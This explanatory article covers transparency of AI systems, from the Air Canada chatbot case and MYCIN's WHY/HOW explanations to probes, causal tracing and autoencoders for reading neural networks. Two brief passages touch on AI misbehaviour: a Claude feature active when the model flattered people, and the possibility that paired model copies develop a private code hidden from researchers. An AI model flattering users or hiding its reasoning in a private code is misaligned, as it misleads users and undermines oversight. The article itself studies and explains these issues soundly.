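# Transparency in AI systems: stored knowledge, execution traces and the limits of explanation

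## What transparency of an AI system means

Transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which a given person can know what the system stores, how it works or what it did on a particular occasion. A program may be transparent to an engineer who knows it thoroughly but not to a customer who knows nothing about it. The two main ways to get such knowledge are to read what the system has stored and to follow the steps it took in a single case. Rule-based programs, neural networks and AI agents differ a good deal in how far they allow either.

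Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer flies to a grandparent's funeral at full fare and asks afterwards for the reduced bereavement fare. The agent looks up the booking, retrieves a policy page and sends a refusal. The customer can now ask three things. The first is what the system had stored, including whether there was a rule about late requests and what it was. The second is what the system did that day, including which page it opened and what the booking record contained. The third is what its records were about, such as whether "travel completed" in the database means that the customer flew or only that the departure date has passed.

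In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt relied on this and bought tickets, but the airline's staff refused the refund because its policy ruled out requests after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal decided the case knowing almost nothing about the software, because Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot.

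### The basic vocabulary

A representation is an internal state or structure that stands for something. The refund rule and the database entry for the booking are both representations. The philosopher David Chalmers, who clarifies much of the terminology in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the example of the symbol "2", which represents the number two. He adds that a pattern of activity in a neural network might similarly represent Paris or cats.

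An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (here the booking database and the email program), reading the results and acting on them. Its execution trace is a record of the steps, inputs, tool calls and outputs of one run. A good trace also includes provenance, the recorded relations between items, such as which policy page the stated reason came from. An explanation tells someone why the system produced its output. It is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the output, not just a plausible one. In an audit, an authorised outsider checks claims about the system against evidence. If the airline claims that its agent applies the published policy, an auditor might compare that policy with the traces of a thousand refusals.

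Most agents today run on a language model, a neural network that produces text. Neural networks compute largely by multiplying and adding. A very small example is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron for refund requests could have a threshold of 2 and three yes-or-no inputs: a death in the immediate family (multiplied by 2), a request within 90 days (by 1) and travel already completed (by −2). If a bereaved customer applies in time and before flying, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, and the perceptron returns 1, which means the request is approved. If the customer applies in time but after flying, the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and it returns 0, which means the request is refused.

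The multipliers 2, 1 and −2 are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every customer. The sums 3 and 1 are activations, temporary numbers that the network computes for one input. Chalmers compares weights and activations with a person's beliefs. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A network would hold a dormant belief like this in its weights, while an active judgement would show up in its activations. Anybody can read the −2 in the refund perceptron as a rule against late requests, because the input has a label. But a language model has billions of weights, and the units between its input and its output have no labels.

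### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer program beyond its output. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For the refund agent, functional transparency would be knowing the logic of the policy it applies, structural transparency would be knowing how its software carries out that logic, and run transparency would be knowing what happened with this customer's booking on the server used that afternoon.

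Her example of a missing algorithm comes from climate science. Modellers build a large climate model by joining smaller ones, such as models of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation, and they must adjust the whole each time they add a part. Many of the adjustments are kludges, local patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory. The model cannot run without these patches, and they may have changed its algorithm, even though it may still appear to have a tidy one. Nobody can say what scientific purpose a given patch serves.

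Code can be opaque even when the algorithm is clear. A scientist may know exactly which calculation she wants and call one of Python's ready-made integration functions. The function accepts many types of data and may perform a different calculation from the one she intended, without giving an error message. Rereading her own code does not help, because the mismatch is between her expectations and a function that somebody else wrote. Cosmologists met a similar problem when the Dark Energy Survey team ran the same model through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and the comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not known about.

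Creel's example for the single run is telescopes that scientists send up on balloons to measure the background radiation of the universe. Powerful cosmic rays flip bits, the ones and zeros in the instruments' electronics, and corrupt the data, so the output can be wrong even when the algorithm and the code are right. She also counts faulty input data as a problem with the run. Courts in the United States use risk scores that draw on prior arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the input data are skewed in a way that doesn't appear in the algorithm or the code.

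Creel argues that none of the three kinds of knowledge guarantees the others. An algorithm is abstract, and programmers can write it in many languages and arrangements, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to know how a particular program is structured. Tracing a program does not guarantee knowledge of its algorithm either. A person can in principle trace any program line by line, but one path reveals little about the rest, and the only path short enough to follow might be one that ends immediately in an error message. Tracing every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and would still not show how the steps work together or how much each contributed. Creel is arguing against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also yield the algorithm. Her best example is neural networks. Someone with the weights and an image can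 calculate every unit's response, and so the final classification, but have no idea why the network sorts images as it does.

Transparency about the code is less independent of transparency about the algorithm than Creel suggests. She defines structural transparency as understanding how the code brings about its result, and it is hard to see how anyone could fully understand this without knowing the algorithm. Her examples support a narrower claim that matters more in practice, which is that someone can have access to every line of code, or every number, without understanding it. If an airline published the whole source code of its refund agent, including the weights, that alone would not tell anyone what rule the agent applies.

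Even with all three forms, an observer may not know what the records were about. The philosopher Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, treats this as a separate kind of opacity. An observer can understand how a model operates without knowing what in the world it represents, or the reverse. Someone could follow every operation on the field "travel completed" without learning that it changes at midnight on the departure date, whether or not the passenger boarded.

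### Two conditions for a store worth reading

If reading every number is not enough, a store of knowledge must meet some further standard for inspection to be useful. The standard used here goes back to the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. His doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), presents a version of the programming language LISP in which a running program can inspect and alter its own workings. The prologue sets out the knowledge representation hypothesis, an assumption he attributed to most AI researchers of the time. It holds that any machine that behaves intelligently contains structures that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally read them as statements of what the system knows. Second, the structures play an essential part in causing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anybody reads them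 that way.

Smith gives the example of a system that people would say knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. The system should contain an ingredient that people take to stand for this fact, and the same ingredient should cause the system to answer questions about dinosaur habitats as it does. This causation is purely mechanical. When a LISP interpreter, the program that carries out LISP instructions, turns (+ 2 3) into 5, it responds only to the shape of the numerals. What a symbol stands for is therefore separate from what it makes the system do.

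Smith saw no reason to accept the strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing has to work this way, and he was sceptical even of the weaker claim that somebody could build such a machine. The survey *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) reports that some researchers still disagree with the hypothesis, notably the connectionists, who work with neural networks. Even if intelligence needs no such structures, the two conditions are still a good test of transparency, because a store is inspectable only if it meets both.

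The course slides of Brachman and Levesque (2005), *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, show the difference with two tiny programs that report the colours of things. One consists of instructions such as printing "It's green" if the question is about grass. The other keeps its facts in a separate list, including that grass consists of vegetation and that vegetation is green, and uses a general procedure to work out the answer from them. Both programs print the same line about grass, but only the one with the list contains the reason, "because grass is a form of vegetation". Both also contain a deliberate mistake, that the sky is yellow. In the program with the list, a reader can find that entry, change it to blue, and see the answer change, which is a practical way to check the causal condition. However, building the knowledge into the instructions almost always makes a program faster.

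A store can be readable without governing what the system says. Air Canada's page on bereavement travel was readable, and the chatbot's reply even linked to it. Yet the reply contradicted the page, so the rule on the page did not govern it. When Moffatt complained, a representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, which suggests that the page and the chatbot had separate contents. An inspector who had read only the page would have understood the policy but been wrong about what the chatbot was telling customers.

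Weights usually fail in the opposite way, because they cause the behavior but can't be read as statements. If a network of many thousands of units, trained on past decisions, replaced the refund perceptron, its weights would cause its refusals, and changing enough of them would change the refusals. But no single weight could be read as a statement about funerals or deadlines, and nobody could read the policy off the whole network without further analysis. Sometimes there is no structure to find. People may say that a chess program has the goal of bringing a knight out early because it regularly does so, but Brachman and Levesque point out that the program may contain no representation of that goal.

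### Who is asking

Whether a person can read a store "correctly" depends on the person. Humphreys defined a process as opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know every element of it that matters, and Greif adds that people differ both in what they know and in which elements matter to them. Four kinds of people commonly ask about the refund agent. A user, such as a customer or clerk, wants to know whether to rely on its answer. The person affected by a decision, who may never have used the system, wants to know why it went against them and what would change it. The developer wants to find and fix the fault. The auditor wants evidence that does not depend on the airline's own account.

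Chalmers's main distinction is between these audiences. Interpretability, in his narrower sense, is explanation for theorists, meaning scientists and AI researchers who want to know how a system works, and it is often highly technical. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, especially users and people affected by a decision, and it is typically non-technical. A patient who asks why the software diagnosed a particular disease wants this second kind of explanation, and a description of the network's internal mechanisms would not answer the question.

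LIME, a method Creel discusses, shows how much an explanation that helps a user can differ from a record of what the system computed. LIME takes one output of a diagnostic system, say "flu", and tests from outside how the system responds to similar cases. It then fits a much simpler model to those responses and gives the doctor the three or four factors that weighed most: sneezing, headache, no fatigue. The diagnostic system never builds such a list itself. A record of the steps it did compute would help its engineers but be useless to the doctor. Creel counts the list as a form of transparency, and it is one for the purpose of spotting an odd correlation. But it is not faithful in the strict sense, because it matches the system's outputs for similar patients without describing how the system arrived at them.

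Creel analyzes only the opacity that troubles skilled people. She leaves out cases where owners conceal their systems and cases where people lack the training to use the information they receive. Customers often face both problems. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, the airline supplied a screenshot of part of its policy page, and the tribunal had to decide the case without learning what sort of program had produced the reply.

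## Rule-based systems that could show their rules and reasoning

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the organisms behind serious infections and choose drugs to treat them. The program displayed questions one at a time, and a doctor could type WHY in response to any of them to see the rule it was trying to apply. MYCIN is a clear example of a system whose stored knowledge and reasoning steps a person could read.

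MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules that came from physicians. Under Rule 9, a short example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means certain. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program put such rules into English. Programmers wrote every rule in LISP from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a template that MYCIN could turn into a phrase. The English was therefore a translation of the same rule that the program ran, and nobody had to write a separate description when adding a new rule. The rules met both conditions for an inspectable store, because doctors could read them and the program used them to produce its advice.

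### How WHY and HOW worked

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To find which organism was causing a patient's meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), the program collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism and tried them one after another. Each condition in a rule then became a new goal, and the program looked for rules that would settle it. For some goals it asked the doctor straight away, and for others only if its rules gave no answer.

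Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, includes a consultation that shows such a chain. Question 23 is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, and prints Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.

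A third WHY brings up Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies when the infection is meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. There is then evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). MYCIN lists the first three conditions as already established. The doctor can now see that the question about Smith's defences helps identify the bacteria causing the meningitis.

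The doctor answers no. MYCIN then uses Rule 343 to conclude that Smith is not immunosuppressed, and Rule 395 to conclude that Smith has not received steroids, so Rule 543 fails on its fourth clause. After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether MYCIN considered steroids. The program replies that Rule 543 could have used this fact but that its fourth clause was already false, and it names Rule 395 and question 23 as the source.

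Each time the user asks WHY, the program moves one step up the chain of rules by looking up which rule has the current goal as a condition and what that rule would conclude. HOW moves down the chain and shows how the program reached a conclusion or would try to reach it. In a dialogue printed by Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks how MYCIN established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and it cites Rule 27 and the certainty factors that this rule supplied. When the doctor asks how it established the gram stain, it replies, "You said so", and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered. To answer like this, MYCIN kept a history tree, which recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal and the clause on which a rule failed.

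These answers were faithful in what they covered, because MYCIN took them from its rules and the record of the run. However, it could not read the code of its own interpreter, the part that decides when to try a rule. Programmers wrote knowledge of the interpreter into the question-answering routines by hand, so a later change to the interpreter could have made the answers wrong. A WHY also usually displayed only one rule. As Wallis and Shortliffe note in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a user who wanted to understand the overall reasoning had to ask for all the rules involved.

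### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon got stuck on one of its simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children (the 1983 article gives the limit as eight years). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The rule left out the reason, which is that tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

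MYCIN could apply its rule against giving tetracycline to children without knowing the reason for it. But a doctor who knows that the rule protects children's teeth can decide to break it when an infection may kill the child and tetracycline would treat it. Clancey also describes an outbreak that the rules did not cover. *Coccidioides* meningitis appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally picked up the organism, because freak winds had carried it to them. An expert who knew how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN had no such knowledge about any disease.

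Clancey discovered the scale of the problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Students need to know why the program asks its questions in a certain order, but the rules did not include the reasons. In the steroids rule, the condition about meningitis comes before the condition about bacteria, so MYCIN settles the general question first. In another rule, the condition that the patient is over 17 comes before the condition that the patient is an alcoholic, so MYCIN does not ask the doctor whether a child is an alcoholic. The people who wrote these rules had reasons for the order but did not record them.

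The order of the rules themselves had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when the rules were entered. The rule about alcoholism was number 535, so the program asked about alcohol before steroids. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the same study, calls this order "completely arbitrary". The record of a consultation showed both kinds of order accurately, but a student reading it could not tell which sequences a physician had chosen and which were accidental.

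MYCIN's rule base also lacked basic medical facts, including that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A white blood cell count is part of a complete blood count, so it makes no sense to ask for the white cell count if nobody has done a complete blood count. In MYCIN's rule language, a programmer could make one condition depend on the other but could not state that one was part of the other.

The certainty factors were also easy to misread. Clancey explains that in rules about causes, they generally combine how strongly the evidence points to a diagnosis with how important it is to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who took the 0.4 for *E. coli* as a 40% chance would have misread the rule, even though it was written in plain English.

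MYCIN still performed well as an adviser, and the simple, uniform rules helped its builders write and test it quickly. But the missing knowledge mattered to people who wanted to learn from the program or change it. When Clancey's group later reorganised the rules, they needed many hours with the people who had written them to find out what individual clauses were for.

### Strategy, structure and support

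Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support, and illustrated them with the steroids rule. Strategy is the plan for choosing which goal or hypothesis to pursue next. For this rule, the plan is to look for facts about the patient that widen the range of possible causes.

Structure is the classification that allows such a plan to find the relevant rules. Steroids are one cause of immunosuppression, which is one way of being a compromised host. The three bacteria in the rule's conclusion are all gram-negative rods, which are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. This classification also explains the chain in the Smith consultation. Rules 343 and 395 are there to save questions, although they look like medical findings. If the answer to the broadest question is no, the program can skip the narrower ones.

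A rule's support is the reason it is right. For example, steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

A doctor who types WHY might mean several things, but MYCIN always treated it as "How is this information useful?" and answered with a rule and a goal. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the other meanings.

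### Separating strategy from medicine

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated the diagnostic plan from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a plan of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules for carrying out the tasks. None of them refers to medicine. Under one metarule, roughly, the program should apply the rules about any fact strongly associated with the current hypothesis. The program fills in the fact and the hypothesis from a separate store of medical knowledge.

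According to Clancey, one metarule in this system has the program pursue unusual causes if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the label "unusual causes" and finds gram-negative rods among them. It then asks whether the patient is a compromised host before asking about any particular sign of weak defences, such as a low white cell count. MYCIN did this with two negative rules, whereas this system follows a stated plan.

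When a user asks WHY, NEOMYCIN gives its current task and the reason for choosing it. In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient has a fever. When the doctor asks why, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asks about granulomas, small clusters of inflamed tissue, and explains that a history of them makes tuberculosis more likely. Both questions are part of the same task, testing a hypothesis, but the explanations differ because the questions come from different metarules. The doctor can also request an abstract version of an explanation, without the medical details.

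NEOMYCIN could therefore explain a good deal of strategy, and it had an explicit classification of diseases. It could not explain support, because it contained no account of why steroids lead to infection. Hasling and colleagues note that it also could not yet explain why a metarule (a rule about rules) failed, why the metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. Clancey had found a hidden ordering in MYCIN's rules, and he admits that the order of NEOMYCIN's metarules also contained an unstated preference for comparing diseases at the same level of the classification before moving to more specific ones.

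Hasling and colleagues report that, in trials, people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

### Keeping the reasons behind a program

William Swartout worked on the missing support using a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows use it and ask questions aloud. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others asked why an action was sensible, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. A few did not understand the program's own questions. One was unsure whether kidney function that was stable but abnormal counted as "stable".

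The old program could translate its code into English, so it could answer questions about its method, but it answered questions about its reasons poorly. If the user asked why it had asked for the blood calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It did not say that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. The programmers knew this when they wrote the code, but the code could work without including that fact. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a person can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

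His solution was to have a second program write the first one and keep a record of its reasoning. This program, the Writer, is part of the XPLAIN system and draws on two separate stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about cause and effect. For example, a high level of digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood have the same effect. The domain principles contain general methods, such as reducing the dose if a finding about the patient adds to a danger of the drug.

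The Writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it down into smaller goals. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle, finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes a step for each. It continues until it reaches basic operations such as addition, and it saves the whole tree of goals together with the facts and principles that led to each step.

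When a user of the finished program asks why it needs the potassium level, XPLAIN takes the answer from the tree. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same tendency in the heart, that this may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that the program therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. When the calcium question comes next, it gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity with potassium.

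XPLAIN's justifications are better than explanatory text that someone adds to the code later. As Swartout points out, such text can stop matching what the program does, because people can change one without changing the other. XPLAIN gives the reasons that the Writer used to produce the step. These show that the step follows from the domain model and the principles, but not that either is correct. A wrong causal link in the model would lead to a wrong step with an equally fluent justification.

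XPLAIN left some choices unexplained, such as the numerical weights, which the developer supplied. The old program multiplied the dose by 0.75 for high calcium and by 0.67 for an underactive thyroid, and the causal links alone would not explain why the two figures differed. XPLAIN also did not address the confusion about "stable" kidney function, since that would have required a model of how the user's understanding of the word differed from the system's.

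### Whether more knowledge would close the gap

Clancey's analysis of the tetracycline rule suggests that even systems like XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN could not be made fully transparent by writing down everything relevant. Every step in a causal explanation can be explained in finer detail. He expands the rule into a chain in which the drug binds in growing bone, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable change to the body, and so the doctor should not give the drug. But someone could still ask how the binding happens and which molecules take part, and a few more steps lead into the theory of chemical bonds.

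In practice, people stop asking why once they reach a familiar reason. Most readers are satisfied when they hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, and nobody asks why people don't want black teeth. Clancey noticed that good explanations of MYCIN's rules often became more general instead of more detailed. A physician would explain the steroids rule by saying that the patient's defences are down, without describing how steroids act on immune cells.

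How much detail an explanation should include depends on who is asking, and Wallis and Shortliffe tried to build a program that accounts for this. The builders rate the complexity of each concept, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. In their example, an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones through a chain of causes. The program tells a user at level 3 that the gland raises calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. If the user wants more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. When a user at level 7 asks about bone breakdown, it describes the cells and the signalling molecule involved. Wallis and Shortliffe concede that builders must always limit the detail somewhere, either because nobody knows the mechanism or because more detail would not be useful.

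Explanation can still help even though it has no natural stopping place. XPLAIN's answer is much more useful to a doctor who asks about potassium than the old program's. Adding knowledge can fill a gap for a particular person if the builders foresee the question and the person knows enough to follow the answer. Clancey's own attempt at adding support left much to the reader. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule that links alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms pass from the mouth and throat to the lungs and makes the patient susceptible. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels from the lungs to the brain's membranes in the blood.

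A satisfying explanation may also be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited this explanation by the time Clancey wrote, but he still considered it a useful memory aid.

Clancey had originally thought of a rule's support, or justification, as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why the builders changed an earlier model and what had gone wrong when people used it. He argued that people can produce any number of rationales for or against a representation as circumstances change. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

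This seems right about the decision to adopt a rule but less so about the facts behind it. Whether discoloured teeth are a good enough reason to withhold tetracycline from a child depends on people's purposes, as the case of the dying child shows, but the drug's effect on teeth does not. A record of a rule's support therefore needs to separate the facts from the decision to adopt the rule, so that a later reader can accept the facts and still reject the rule.

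Clancey also came to see a drawback in making everything explicit. Suppose a program follows the general advice to ask broad questions before narrow ones. Its builders could replace this advice with the exact conditions under which it makes sense, for example when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then need information on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop following the advice in situations its builders had not listed, even where the advice would have helped.

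Clancey's most general conclusion was about "glass box" design, which aims to build systems that people can see into. Drawing on work by Etienne Wenger, he wrote that this transparency is a relation between a system's design and the practices of a community, not an inherent property of the system. NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases was open to anyone who could read, but a student would also need to know why doctors classify diseases at all, where the classification came from, when it misleads and how specialists settle disagreements about it. Clancey offered no experiment to support this view. He still thought that his division into strategy, structure and support held up. He said that in 1975, before building a tutoring program, he would have tried showing medical students what MYCIN could do, then challenging them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

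## Reading what a neural network has stored

A doctor could check what MYCIN had stored about steroids by reading Rule 543, because people had written the rule in medical terms. Training sets the weights of a neural network, so no one has written out what it stores. Researchers who suspect that a network represents something, such as whether a customer has already flown, have to find the representation and then show that they have read it correctly.

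A claim that "this network represents X" must meet four conditions. Someone must be able to decode X from the network's internal state, the network must use that state to produce its output, the label X must be exactly right, and the account must be complete enough that what it leaves out would not overturn it. The first two conditions resemble Smith's two conditions for a readable store. They also match the criteria of information and use that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Her third criterion is that misrepresentation must be possible. If a state stands for "the customer has flown", it should be able to occur when the customer has not flown, and the network should then make the corresponding mistake.

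A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of activations, called a vector, and dozens of layers modify this vector in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Most of the methods below read the vectors, so they show what is active while the model processes a particular text. Researchers have to infer what the weights store, either from many such readings or from the effects of changing the weights.

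### Decoding a feature with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. Suppose someone records the vector h from the refund agent's model as it reads each of a thousand bookings, half of them for completed trips. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until p is close to 1 for completed trips and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works on new bookings, the activations carry information about whether the trip took place.

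Chalmers discusses a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues used a network trained on texts about a miniature world, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They used probes to predict from the network's activations whether statements like "the chest contains the key" were true in that world. The probes succeeded in certain parts of the network, which suggests that those parts tracked where things were.

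A good score can also come from the probe's own learning. A vector may have thousands of entries, and a flexible classifier can use them to memorise which answer goes with which word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. A probe that gets 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task would reveal little about the network.

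Even a selective probe finds only a correlation. The refund model might carry a trace of the flight date that no later layer uses. A probe also finds only what somebody decided to look for, and it needs training examples with known answers. Such examples are easy to get for a miniature world but much harder to get for what a model represents as true in ordinary use.

### Testing whether the network uses it

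Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the relevant activations and observing the effect on its output. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a network trained on the board game Othello. They used probes to identify, from the network's activations, which squares held black tiles and which held white. They then altered the activations so that the reading for one square changed from black to white. The network's next moves fit the altered board better than the real one. The experiment also meets Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, because the internal state was wrong about the game and the moves were wrong in the corresponding way.

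Researchers use a related method, causal tracing, to look for where a language model stores a fact. In the best-known case, from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations at one place at a time to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the last layer, where an effect is expected, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers altered the weights of that layer to favour "Rome", the model placed the tower in Rome and also advised visitors to fly there. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not given the model a fact it could use in both directions.

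Causal tracing can show where information passes during a run without showing where the model stores a fact or the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit to that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 result that a component's interpretability only weakly predicts its usefulness for steering a model's behaviour. The project tries to avoid this problem by training networks whose units are sparse and distinct from the start, instead of searching for such units afterwards.

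### Finding features and naming them

Someone who trains a probe chooses the labels in advance and may choose slightly wrong ones. In the Othello network, linear probes did poorly at separating black tiles from white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the tiles of the player about to move from the opponent's. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but theSecond set matched how the network represented it.

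Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without choosing labels first. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so reading units one by one is not much use. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then uses the list to build an approximation ĥ of the original vector. In its standard form, training minimises

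‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where no feature can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that the cheapest way to describe a vector is with features that each stand for one thing.

A person or another model names each feature, because this training does not. The method, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, is to look at the inputs on which the feature is most active and write down what they have in common. A label that works well on those inputs may fail on different data.

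In 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers reports that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. The set of features also had gaps, since only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own features.

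Chalmers also points out that other bridges could activate the Golden Gate feature. Either the network was mistaking those bridges for the Golden Gate, or the feature stood for something broader and the label was too narrow. A list of the most strongly activating texts is not enough to tell which. Seeing what the network did next would help, since a mention of San Francisco would suggest a mistake. Another feature was labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered people. But a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, so the feature may have corresponded to a way of behaving rather than a concept.

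In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. The result shows that simpler tools can do better when people already know which concept they want. It does not show that the features are meaningless, and it leaves open whether autoencoders are good for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

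Later work has found problems with the features themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether copying the values of five features from one prompt to another changes which verb form a model prefers. With standard autoencoders, this failed on all 512 prompts for GPT-2 and all 264 eligible prompts for another small model, Pythia-160M. Two alternative versions of the autoencoder succeeded on about 9% and 7% of the GPT-2 prompts. The models are small and old, and the test edited only five features, so the result may not apply to larger models or edits. But it is a clear case of an autoencoder describing activations without giving researchers control over what the model did with them.

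### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

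Both copies first train on summaries of the text that a model has just read, and at this stage they recover about 30% to 40% of the variation in the vectors. Further training raises this to 60% to 80%. The training objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

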